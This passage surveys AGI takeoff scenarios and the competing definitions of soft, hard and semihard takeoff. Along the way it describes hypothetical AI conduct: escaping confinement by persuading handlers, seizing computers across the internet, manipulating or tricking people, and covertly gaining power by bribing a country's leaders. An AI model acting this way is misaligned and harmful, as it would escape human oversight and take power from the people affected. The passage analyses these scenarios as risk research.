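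Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is a less clear case. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with computers comparable to the brains of reptiles, then mammals, then primates and finally, in the 2030s, humans. But those four decades cover the rise to human-level intelligence, and a takeoff starts only after that. In the book on Vinge's list, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, which allows about ten years for the takeoff.

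Moravec did think people could keep control for some time after that. Robots would run the companies, but only humans would vote, and they would tax the companies to pay for their own comfortable retirement. The companies' software would have something like the whole of corporate law built in as motives. The machines would sometimes interpret these laws creatively, so people would need "a period of tuning" to get the intended meaning across. This is close to the gradual correction that Bugaj and Goertzel wanted, but they would have hated the rest of the plan. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

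### Competition among AGIs

Bugaj and Goertzel doubted that anyone could identify every dangerous person and organisation and keep them all from building an AGI. They concluded that people who want ethical AGIs should vigorously build and teach their own. In a slow rise, though, the dangerous people and organisations would also have time to finish theirs.

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention an argument that a soft takeoff could be just as bad as a hard one, because many AGIs would compete and those least burdened with goals such as respecting human values would prevail. They don't commit themselves to this argument, and they contrast it with Yudkowsky's view that a hard takeoff is the worst case because it leaves people the least time to prepare and correct errors. They also warn that an eventual takeoff would be harder to contain if AGIs had already spread throughout the economy.

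Suppose two companies have AGIs that design drugs. The first AGI follows Goertzel and Pitt's advice and consults people before it changes itself. The second doesn't, and its improved version is on sale while the first is still waiting for a reply. Customers and investors switch to the second company, and the first has to drop the consultations or go out of business. This can happen even if nobody wants a ruthless AGI. The argument applies most strongly to a controlled ascent, because the restraint that keeps it slow also puts the company at a disadvantage. An uncontrolled ascent may be slow because the work is difficult, and that difficulty slows rivals too.

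Moravec, by contrast, counted on competition to keep people safe. He wanted antitrust rules to break up overgrown robot companies, and built-in laws to make honest companies act together against outlaws. The companies would also have to please human customers to survive. But he expected them to understand human psychology so well that they could manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers", and a company that can do that doesn't have to be good for its customers. Similarly, Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AGI could respect everybody's property rights and still trick people into a series of bargains that left them with almost nothing.

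Goertzel and Pitt take another possible answer from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In a community of AGIs with roughly similar ethics and power, the others could correct any member that went wrong. This would be easier if they could inspect one another's thoughts, which favours machines that store their knowledge as explicit logical statements. But most AGI researchers doubt that a machine built entirely that way could reach advanced AGI. Goertzel and Pitt also concede that the community might be powerless if one member went through a hard takeoff and its ethics changed in the process. Even without a hard takeoff, rival companies have no particular reason to give their AGIs similar ethics.

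Someone would therefore have to enforce common rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that humans and narrow AIs could not do this alone, because even a soft takeoff eventually gives AGIs great power. Some of the enforcers would have to be AGIs that reliably shared human values. But if people knew how to build such AGIs, the right design might bring a good outcome even in a hard takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy would therefore rather work on safe designs than on fitting AGIs into society.

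Calling a soft takeoff just as bad still seems too strong. Competition takes time to drive out the more careful AGIs, and meanwhile people can see which companies are cutting corners, pass laws against it and keep working on safer designs. But they would have to restrain every powerful AGI, including those whose makers stood to gain most from refusing to comply.

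## Hard takeoff: a rise too fast to correct

Teaching ethics by example and correction takes time, and a hard takeoff leaves no time for it once it has begun. Bugaj and Goertzel define this scenario as one in which an AGI becomes more intelligent until it reaches an "inflection point" that nobody can locate beforehand. Its intelligence then shoots up from a level that people understand to one far beyond them. They report guesses that this would take anywhere from a few milliseconds to months.

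### Speed and loss of comprehension

In a hard takeoff, the rise has to be very fast and has to end at a level people can't understand. Either could happen without the other. If an AGI went overnight from the abilities of a ten-year-old to those of a good engineer, its teachers could ask it the next morning what it now thought about lying, and continue teaching it. If it took forty years to become incomprehensible, they would have had forty years to teach it first. When both conditions hold, people are too slow to correct the machine during the rise, and afterwards they can't follow its reasoning well enough to tell what needs correcting.

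Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a hard takeoff in terms of power instead of comprehension, with the AGI taking effective control of the world. This goes further than baffling everyone, which a machine could do on a computer with no network connection. Bugaj and Goertzel say only that the AGI would potentially be vastly more powerful than people. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom suggested that an isolated machine might get from bafflement to control by persuading its handlers to let it out, even if it could communicate only by text.

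### Initial conditions

Bugaj and Goertzel say that the outcome of a hard takeoff has a "sensitive dependence upon initial conditions". The phrase comes from chaos theory, where it means that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a huge one, as in the weather. Here the initial conditions are the goals, ethics and abilities that the AGI has when the takeoff begins.

The outcome depends on the AGI's starting values because people can't change anything later. Its final values are those values plus any changes it makes to them during its rise. Small errors in the starting values could compound, because an AGI that rewrites itself uses its current judgment to approve each change. If every rewrite doubled a small distortion, ten rewrites would make it about a thousand times as large. The errors might also stay small, so that a machine that valued honesty slightly too little would go on valuing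 it slightly too little.

Great power can also make a small error serious, even if the error doesn't grow. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Yudkowsky's example of an AGI that has most human values but doesn't care about novelty. That indifference would be a quirk in a person, but the AGI might fill the solar system with minds that have one extremely satisfying experience over and over.

Since nobody can locate the inflection point, the AGI's makers have to treat the launch as their deadline. Bugaj and Goertzel therefore want empathy and logical ethics in the AGI's code by then. This is in tension with their belief that a machine learns ethics from experience, not from written principles. Their demand for a capped stage helps to reconcile the two, because a machine that had already lived among people under a cap could start with experience of hundreds of moral decisions and its teachers' reactions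 to them.

### Rich ethics or a single goal

Bugaj and Goertzel think that a rapidly improving mind would "easily rationalize itself out of" initial ethics that was too rigid or simplistic, whether it was a list of prohibitions or a single top goal of being nice. They grant that simple ethics has some merit as a starting point, since simpler code leaves less room for mistakes, but a machine that learns soon moves away from its starting point.

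They give examples of how quickly a short rule becomes hard to apply. An AGI told not to harm sentient beings has to decide whether a sleeping person is sentient, and whether a dead person is, if future technology could revive them. When it improves its own code, it has to decide whether it owes anything to the old version, since the new one may be a different being. In a hard takeoff, the AGI could face that question at every rewrite, with nobody there to help answer it.

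Bugaj and Goertzel would instead give the AGI an ethics that allows for contradictions and uncertainty, accommodates people who want incompatible things, and includes empathy. They expect such an ethics to stand up better to repeated rational analysis. Presumably an AGI that expects hard cases has less reason to abandon its ethics when it meets one.

Four years earlier, Bostrom had argued nearly the opposite, that an agent has no reason to change its goal if the change would make that goal less likely to be achieved. An AGI whose top goal is to be friendly to people might consider rewriting itself to want something else. It would judge this option, like every other, by its current goal. It would reject the change, because it would be less likely to help people if it stopped caring about them. Bostrom compares it to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you.

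Bugaj and Goertzel quote from the passage that follows this argument. There, Bostrom concedes that the reasoning may not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal, but says it does apply to a superintelligence with a clearly identified top goal. Bugaj and Goertzel leave out his next sentence, where he calls this a good reason to build a superintelligence with such a goal.

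They accept that engineers could build a system organised under one goal, but doubt that it would satisfy their five imperatives. It would be logically coherent, but it might have little experience of acting on the goal and be hard for others to understand. They also think humans have many competing motives partly because the world is complicated, so any sufficiently capable AGI would eventually face the same conflicts.

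The two sides disagree about whether reasoning can change a mind's top goal. Bostrom holds that a mind with a top goal reasons about how to achieve it and has no other standard by which to reject it. Bugaj and Goertzel hold that ethical judgment can't be separated from the rest of thinking, so a mind that becomes much better at thinking will also rethink its ethics. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later stated a more general form of his premise, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

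Bostrom's argument is stronger, at least for a machine that really has a single top goal. People rationalise their way out of a rule only when they have a reason to want to break it. Someone who argues himself out of a diet wants something the diet forbids, but an AGI whose only final goal is to be nice has no competing desire. Bostrom's argument doesn't show that the goal is a good one, however, and a goal that is too simple may be dangerous in a hard takeoff because the machine keeps it. He himself warns of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

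So Bugaj and Goertzel may be right to want a rich starting ethics, though for a different reason from theirs. But an AGI with many competing values is in the position that Bostrom ascribes to humans, and his argument gives no assurance that it will keep them. It might settle a conflict between mercy and fairness by giving fairness less weight, and do so again the next time it rewrites itself. Bostrom suggests a possible way round this. The makers need not spell out everything they want, because they could ask the superintelligence to estimate what people would want if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. That request is short but covers a great deal. It still has to be the right request, and carrying it out has to be one of the machine's goals.

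### Why expect a hard takeoff?

The 2007 essay gives no argument that a hard takeoff is likely. Yudkowsky made that argument a year later in a series of essays, part of a debate with Hanson, who preferred to extrapolate from past economic growth. Yudkowsky described several ways steady progress can turn into a sudden jump.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with cascades, in which one advance makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and records led to writing. Yudkowsky guesses that our ancestors' brains improved in a similar way. Natural selection didn't speed up, but one improvement made the next possible until humans were far ahead of chimpanzees.

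In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further atoms that each one splits. If k is below 1, a single split leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) splits in total. For k = 0.9994, that is about 1,700 splits before the reaction dies out. For k = 1.0006, the value in Fermi's reactor, the sum grows without limit. The reactor's neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, enough time for a 16,000-fold rise.

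An AGI might behave similarly. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one more of the same size, the AGI stalls, and if it leads to slightly more than one, it takes off. An AGI that will stall and one that will take off might look almost the same to their makers beforehand. Yudkowsky admits that the analogy is inexact, because atoms split the same way every time, whereas a programmer has to think of a new improvement each time.

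He used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He expected an AI's progress to jump once the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

Recursion means that improvements also improve the process that produces them. In *Recursion, Magic*, written the next day, Yudkowsky explains why this doesn't always lead to runaway improvement. He imagines a compiler that speeds up programs, including itself, and uses the time it saves to look for ways to speed itself up further. If the first round makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and it never gets past 25%. In the reactor analogy, k is only 0.2.

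EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer. It followed rules of thumb and had other rules for changing them, which could also be changed. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and developed one to investigate cases close to extremes. It became champion of a space-battle game without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because it lacked insight and made its changes blindly or by simple procedures.

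He also thought that an AI might suddenly get far more resources. For example, an AGI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It could then rent a huge amount of computing power or break into poorly secured computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made it only ten times as fast, the work would take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement would run on all the new machines. An AGI that already used the largest computers in existence would have much less to gain.

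### The keyhole

Yudkowsky bases his argument against a soft takeoff on recursion. While people do the research, he says, the researchers stay roughly the same, so progress can follow a smooth curve for decades. Once the AI does the research, each improvement to the AI also changes the researcher. He expected the AI's progress either to peter out quickly or to explode. For the AI to keep improving at a pace people could follow, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

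Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives another reason to doubt that returns would diminish quickly enough to prevent an explosion. Human engineers have made computer chips exponentially faster. He argues that they shouldn't have managed this if chips had been getting harder to improve that quickly. The difficulty would have to increase suddenly just as AIs took over the work, which would be a strange coincidence.

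Some of the mathematics supports him. Suppose an AI's capability, A, grows at the rate cAʳ, where c and r are constants. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, explains that growth is exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is even slightly greater, capability would in theory become infinite at a finite date, though something in the real world would stop it first. The paper notes that economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge", which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a keyhole.

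A soft takeoff can also be slower than exponential. If r lies between 0 and 1, capability keeps growing without levelling off or exploding. With r = ½, it grows roughly as the square of time, and a machine could pass human level and keep improving for decades. The constant c also matters because it sets the speed of growth. People could easily live with exponential growth if capability doubled every ten years, but they couldn't follow it if capability doubled every hour.

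Yudkowsky also argued that an AI could work at a vast range of speeds, and people could keep up with only a few of them. This argument is less convincing because the starting speed isn't random. People build the AGI and at first do most of the work of improving it, so it starts at a human pace. Yudkowsky also didn't think every self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 essay, he wrote that most AIs "won't hockey-stick" and that a recursive loop could stay stuck for a billion years.

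How long each cycle takes may matter as much as whether k is above 1. In 2013, Yudkowsky pointed out that Fermi's reaction could not have kept going without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, so the neutron level took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to respond. Having to build a chip factory would slow an AGI as the late neutrons slowed the reactor. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff from an AI that could improve itself a great deal before it needed new factories.

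*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines the generation time as the time taken by one trip around the loop. Capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each new version of an AGI took six months to train and test, people would always have six months to examine the latest one. They could still face a hard takeoff, because a single new version might be beyond their understanding.

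### Three routes

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort hard takeoffs by what increases: the amount of hardware, its speed, or the quality of the software.

The first route is a hardware overhang. Computers become cheap and powerful while the software for an AGI is still missing. When somebody finally writes it, there is already enough hardware to run thousands or millions of copies, and its makers can send every improvement to all of them. The copies take over more and more work, and people come to depend on them. The size of the overhang depends on how much computing a mind needs. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer managed about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moravec had estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁴, which would make that machine equal to a hundred brains. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷, it was equal to a tenth of one. (Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the units for brains and computers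 aren't directly comparable.)

The software also has to improve in a large step. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that many upgrades of 1% each would change things more gradually than a single upgrade from chimpanzee level to human level.

In a speed explosion, an AGI that thinks at human speed designs faster hardware and moves onto it. Each generation then takes less time to design than the last, until the AGI reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation of ever-shorter doublings describes this route but leaves out manufacturing. If people need three months to build each new chip, every generation takes at least three months, however fast the AGI thinks. A rapid speed explosion therefore needs largely automated factories, which Sotala and Yampolskiy think may exist by the time anyone builds an AGI.

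The third route is Good's intelligence explosion, driven by *qualitatively* better minds. This can happen only if there are powerful improvements that also speed up the search for more. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, objected that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to use its resources on improving itself alone. But he thought that a community of AGIs trading together could improve rapidly and leave humans behind.

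Only the intelligence explosion clearly meets both of Bugaj and Goertzel's conditions. A million copies of a human-level AGI could overwhelm a society even if people understood each one. An AGI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. People might understand all of it but could never catch up. The routes could also combine, since an AGI with spare hardware could use it to look for better software.

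Sotala and Yampolskiy also explain why people might not see the change coming. While humans and AGIs share the research, the human part limits the overall speed. If the AGIs' part takes almost no time, halving the time humans take doubles the speed, which may not look alarming, but cutting it to 1% makes the work a hundred times as fast. A laboratory could automate one task after another for years and see only modest gains until it automated the last few.

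### Whether hard is always worse

Vinge found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. In his 2005 talk, he compared it to a natural disaster that gives no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. It could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, run by people who didn't know they were setting the initial conditions for a superintelligence.

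Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues instead that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if the machines' makers had given them human values and stable goals. The speed of a takeoff is the rate at which the machines' intelligence changes, and the world may change at a different rate. Sarma thinks the word "explosion" misleads people by making them picture upheaval. More intelligent machines would act with more information, insight and skill. For example, well-meaning AGIs of middling ability might spend years reorganising hospitals badly. After a hard takeoff, a superintelligence could plan the whole change before starting, and then make it slowly enough for the staff to adjust.

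This compares a hard takeoff that goes well with a soft takeoff that goes well, but choosing between them also requires knowing how likely each is to go well. Suppose, for illustration, that the makers have an 80% chance of getting the machine's values right if they can correct it along the way, and a 40% chance if they can't. A smoother transition would hardly be worth halving the chance of success. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that larger jumps in capability from one AI to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate AIs do.

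A hard takeoff might avoid the competition among AGIs that makes some people think a soft takeoff would be just as bad. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with its top goal. It could then stop careless companies from building bad successors if it had good values, but nobody could stop it if its values were bad. Yudkowsky, who did much to make people afraid of a hard takeoff, wrote in 2013 that whether it turned out well or badly depended entirely on the AI's goals.

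Sarma is right that a machine can think quickly and still change the world slowly. A team that was sure of the values of its AGI would have no reason to fear the speed of the AGI's rise. But the best way to become sure is to watch the AGI at several levels of intelligence and correct what goes wrong, which requires a slow rise.

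## How much time separates soft from hard

There is no agreed threshold for how long a takeoff must last to count as soft. Between 2001 and 2018, writers on takeoff put the boundary between soft and hard anywhere from a few days to a few years, and some distinguished the two without mentioning time.

### What the definitions measure

The simplest definitions are based on duration. In a mailing-list post, *TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS; input please*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff as a Singularity that took "hours or weeks rather than months or decades", and didn't define soft takeoff. He thought AI was the most likely cause of a hard takeoff, partly because computer chips ran at two billion cycles a second and neurons at about 200, but he said brain-computer interfaces might also produce one.

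In his 2005 talk, Vinge put a hard takeoff at "perhaps less than 100 hours". A soft one takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. These definitions leave no name for a takeoff of six weeks or six months. The old LessWrong wiki fills most of the gap by counting takeoffs that last months as hard.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three takeoff speeds he used. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

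Definitions like these are easy to apply once a takeoff is over, but a limit of 100 hours matters only if people can't do much in that time. Bugaj and Goertzel reported other people's guesses about how long a hard takeoff would take, but their own test was whether people could go on interacting with the machine.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, don't even guess at how long either takeoff would last. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. In it, a hard takeoff gives people no opportunity to intervene, and a soft takeoff permits "significant human intervention". The model doesn't cover a takeoff in which people can intervene only a little, such as by pausing the machine once. Whether people can intervene may also depend on who they are. Barrett and Baum suggest that people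 with brain implants or uploaded minds might keep up with an AI through much of a soft takeoff. They define a hard takeoff as too fast even for these people, so a takeoff that only enhanced people could follow would not be hard.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measured takeoff speed by economic growth. In his test, quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. If the economy skips the slower doubling, the takeoff is fast. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before anyone builds the real thing, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself transform the world.

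At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's test is therefore whether the world spends several years growing at about 19% before it reaches 100%.

In Sotala and Yampolskiy's version, a hard takeoff lasts a few years or less and leaves an AGI in effective control of the world.

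The last column of the table applies each definition to a takeoff that lasts two years.

| Definition | Duration | What it measures | Test | A two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hard: hours or weeks | Length of the Singularity | Whether it is over within weeks | Not hard |
| Vinge, 2005 | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours. Soft: years | Length of the whole transition | Whether it takes days or years | Soft |
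| Bugaj and Goertzel, 2007 | No threshold; reported guesses for hard run from milliseconds to months | Growth in an AGI's intelligence | Whether people can keep interacting with it | Depends on the people |
| LessWrong wiki | Hard: minutes, days or months. Soft: years or decades | Time an AGI spends improving itself | Whether it takes months or years | Soft |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Which of the three ranges it falls in | Moderate |
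| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Hard: a few years or less | Growth in AGIs' power | Whether an AGI gains effective control of the world in that time | Hard, if the AGI gains control |
| Barrett and Baum, 2016 | None | People's opportunity to intervene | Whether they can intervene significantly or not at all | Depends on the people |
| Christiano, 2018 | Slow: a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | World output | Whether the slower doubling comes first | Depends on the years before |

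### A takeoff that lasts two years

Suppose a laboratory finishes a human-level AGI one January. The laboratory releases a better version every two months, and after two years the AGI is more capable than all of humanity combined and effectively controls the world. The engineers test each version and twice send one back for retraining. The national parliament opens an inquiry in the first spring but does not publish its findings until three weeks after the takeoff ends.

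Everyone in the table could agree on these facts and still disagree about what to call them. Vinge would call this takeoff soft, while Sotala and Yampolskiy would call it hard. If Vinge said a hard takeoff was unlikely and Sotala and Yampolskiy said it was likely, they might be predicting the same thing.

The definitions that depend on intervention don't settle the case either. The takeoff was soft for the engineers, who had a dozen chances to correct the machine and used two, but hard for parliament, which never managed to do anything. Bugaj and Goertzel were writing about an AGI's teachers, so they would probably judge by the engineers' chances to intervene and call it soft. It is less clear how Barrett and Baum would classify it, because they list governments, companies, universities and researchers among those who might act to reduce the risk.

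Christiano's distinction between slow and fast takeoff depends on what happened before the laboratory finished its AGI. If less capable AIs had already spread through the economy and doubled world output over the previous four years, the takeoff was slow. If this AGI was the first AI to make much difference to output, and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff was fast, because no complete four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

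### How Sotala and Yampolskiy changed the scheme

Sotala and Yampolskiy present their three scenarios as those of Bugaj and Goertzel, but they changed each one.

Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge one of the changes in a footnote, where they write that Bugaj and Goertzel defined hard takeoff as lasting months or less, though the essay had given only a range of guesses. They chose a longer period because they thought a society might well be unable to respond properly within even a few years. Bugaj and Goertzel had asked how long a machine's teachers would have. A society needs longer than a team of teachers, so the limit is longer even if nobody expects the machine itself to rise more slowly.

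They also defined takeoff by growth in power rather than growth in intelligence. An AGI has power in their sense if it makes decisions itself, or if people come to rely on it to carry out theirs. It might run a company as chief executive, or do the thousands of small jobs that keep the company going. An AGI can gain the second kind of power without becoming more intelligent. Suppose banks, hospitals and electricity companies all install copies of one human-level AGI, and after 18 months none of them can operate without it. This could be a hard takeoff under the 2015 definition, but it isn't a takeoff under the 2007 one, because the AGI is no more intelligent than it was at the start.

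Finally, the cap now applies to all AGIs instead of just one, so the capped scenario describes the future of the whole world, as the takeoff scenarios do. In the 2007 essay, a capped AGI could exist in one laboratory while an uncapped one took off in another.

In the 2015 version, capped intelligence and a hard takeoff can overlap, because the cap still limits intelligence but a hard takeoff is now defined by power. Both would occur if every AGI in the world stayed at human level but copies of one of them gained effective control within two years. This combination isn't far-fetched, since one of Sotala and Yampolskiy's own routes to a hard takeoff is an abundance of cheap hardware for running copies. Bugaj and Goertzel measure all three scenarios by intelligence, so theirs can't overlap in this way for a single machine.

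The definition of soft takeoff changed too. In the essay, an AGI in a soft takeoff might never become superintelligent. In the 2015 version, it becomes far more powerful than humans, so the scenarios no longer cover an uncapped AGI that stalls at human level and stays weak. Sotala and Yampolskiy also kept the old test for soft takeoff, that the timescale should permit ongoing human interaction, alongside their new limit in years for hard takeoff. The engineers in the two-year case interacted with their AGI throughout, so that takeoff fits both definitions.

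The longer limit is still better for judging whether laws and institutions could cope. It is less useful to a team deciding how to train its AGI, because the team could teach it a great deal in two years.

### What became of the cap

Sotala and Yampolskiy kept capped intelligence as a scenario. Other surveys dropped it and kept only soft and hard takeoff, or slow and fast. The LessWrong wiki divides takeoffs only into soft and hard. Barrett and Baum also say there are two types, although they took much of their material from Sotala and Yampolskiy.

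Barrett and Baum kept something like the cap, but as a safety measure that might fail rather than as a possible future, which it had been in 2007. Their fault tree includes "takeoff limits", measures that restrict an AI's ability to improve itself recursively. Such a limit might prevent self-improvement from starting, or stop it before the AI becomes superintelligent. If the limits fail, a hard or soft takeoff follows.

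*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue on LessWrong, lists about a dozen meanings of the word, and none of them involves a deliberate limit on intelligence. The nearest is "no takeoff", in which economic growth never exceeds a high threshold, perhaps 30% in a year. That can happen without anybody restraining an AI, so it is closer to Vinge's null scenario than to a cap. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes takeoffs by their speed and by whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of takeoff as one of three main points of disagreement among forecasters in their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

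It makes sense to separate the cap from the other two scenarios, because soft and hard describe how fast a rise happens, while a cap prevents the rise or ends it early. A hard takeoff can also end at a cap, since an AGI might rise from the level of a child to a cap at the level of an adult within an hour. But a list of speeds alone can suggest that some takeoff is bound to happen and that people can influence only its pace. Although Bugaj and Goertzel doubted that a cap would last, they made readers consider it by listing it.

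### Semihard takeoff

Goertzel later found the two categories, soft and hard, too few. In *Semihard Takeoff* (Goertzel, 2014), he still expected an intelligence explosion, but he regarded a hard takeoff as an especially fast one that might be over in five minutes. He thought such a fast takeoff unlikely, because anyone watching the AGI would probably notice if it started ordering a lot of hardware or using the network in strange ways. One reader replied that AI systems often run for months while their makers go home to sleep, and that some makers might not want to shut them down.

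Goertzel thought a semihard takeoff was far more likely, in which an AGI takes a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it, with various people and institutions involved. An AGI of about human ability would consider it too risky to seize power all at once. It could instead make a fortune on the financial markets and buy the support of a small country's leaders, in Azerbaijan for example. It could then educate and employ people there to do its bidding while it worked on improving itself. The country would get rich and arm itself like any other but would attack nobody, and Goertzel doubted that the United States would risk a world war to stop it. The AGI might not need a plan, since governments and companies would be eager to use early AGIs for everything they could.

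Judged by its duration, a semihard takeoff is soft for Vinge and the LessWrong wiki and moderate for Bostrom. For Sotala and Yampolskiy, it is hard if the AGI ends up in control of the world. It would also be soft by Bugaj and Goertzel's test if the test is only whether people and the machine keep interacting, since the AGI in Azerbaijan deals with people every day.

But these people are its employees, customers and paid politicians, not its teachers. Goertzel says that once a human-level AGI is embedded in society in this way, nobody could feasibly get rid of it. He thinks that preventing semihard takeoffs would require a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship or a war that destroyed modern society. By Barrett and Baum's test, the later part of a semihard takeoff is therefore close to hard, even though it lasts for years and people take part in it throughout. The 2007 definition of soft takeoff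 does not distinguish between taking part in a takeoff and being able to correct it.

People have more influence earlier, while the AGI is near human level and still needs their help. Goertzel finds this stage more worrying, because an AGI that needs help has to bargain for it, and some of the people it bargains with will want things that are very bad for other people. He trusts a well-designed AGI more than a government that owns one.

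The semihard category also exists partly because Goertzel's idea of a hard takeoff had become narrower. In 2007, he and Bugaj had reported guesses that one could take up to several months. If hard now means five minutes and semihard means a few years, a takeoff of three months falls between the two. Goertzel admits that the labels depend on the time scale. He writes that if an AGI took five years to get from a toddler's level to an adult's, and five more to become superhuman, its development would still seem sudden in the context of human history.

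### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of a takeoff depends on where it begins and ends, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has happened are "generally ambiguous". Goertzel measures from slightly below human level. Bostrom measures from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intelligence of present-day humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he puts two milestones in between. The first is the "crossover", after which most of the AI's improvement comes from its own work, and the second is the point at which a single AI is as capable as the whole of human civilisation. A forecaster who measured only to the second milestone would report a shorter time for the same takeoff.

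Other writers time the takeoff by the share of human jobs that AIs can do. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AIs would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. He expected significantly superhuman AIs within another year. If that last stage takes nine months, the takeoff lasts nearly four years from the point when AIs can do 20% of jobs, which makes it soft by the LessWrong wiki's definition. The same definition makes it hard if the takeoff is counted only from the point when AIs can do every job.

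People understand "human level", the obvious starting point, in different ways. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Both might pass for human-level AI, but the forecasts are 69 years apart. Clearer definitions would resolve only some of the disagreement, because people who share definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions, according to Sarma and colleagues.

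An AI may also pass people in some abilities long before others, in which case there is no particular day on which it reaches human level. Tobias Baumann's proposal, described in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, would avoid this problem by tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises. He would also allow measures of time other than the calendar, such as one that adjusts for the pace of political change. If parliaments worked twice as fast as they do now, ten calendar years would count as twenty.

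A government might want to measure takeoff differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* measures it from when AI becomes capable enough to alarm senior officials to when a group of AIs could take over the world if they wanted to. During that period, unusually strong government action is possible and still of some use. Its length depends on the officials as well as the AIs, because the longer officials take to become alarmed, the less time they have left to act.

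### How a slow takeoff can be fast

Christiano called his scenario slow because it is slower than the alternative, but it is extremely fast by ordinary standards. World output would double in four years, at several times the usual rate of growth, and soon afterwards it might double in one. A commenter on the post about terms recalls that Christiano compared it to the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, that is a year and a half, which Sotala and Yampolskiy would count as a hard takeoff. Another commenter thinks Christiano meant something more like five to ten years.

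According to the post, a smooth takeoff may well bring superintelligence sooner than a sudden one, although some people also hear "slow takeoff" as a prediction that advanced AI is a long way off. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI is useful enough to help build the next, so research speeds up early. If AI instead improves in one sudden jump, it contributes little to AI research until near the end, and people have to do most of the work at human speed.

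Progress can be smooth and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily but is too small at first to affect total output. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it is 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, but it grew by less than 80% in the four years before that. No four-year doubling came first, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate with no breakthrough.

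Some people who reject a hard takeoff still expect rapid change. Hanson thought that machine intelligence might make the economy double in months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project could leave all the others behind, which he doubted. His argument against a hard takeoff was that the takeoff would be shared among many projects, which is a separate question from how long people would have to adapt.

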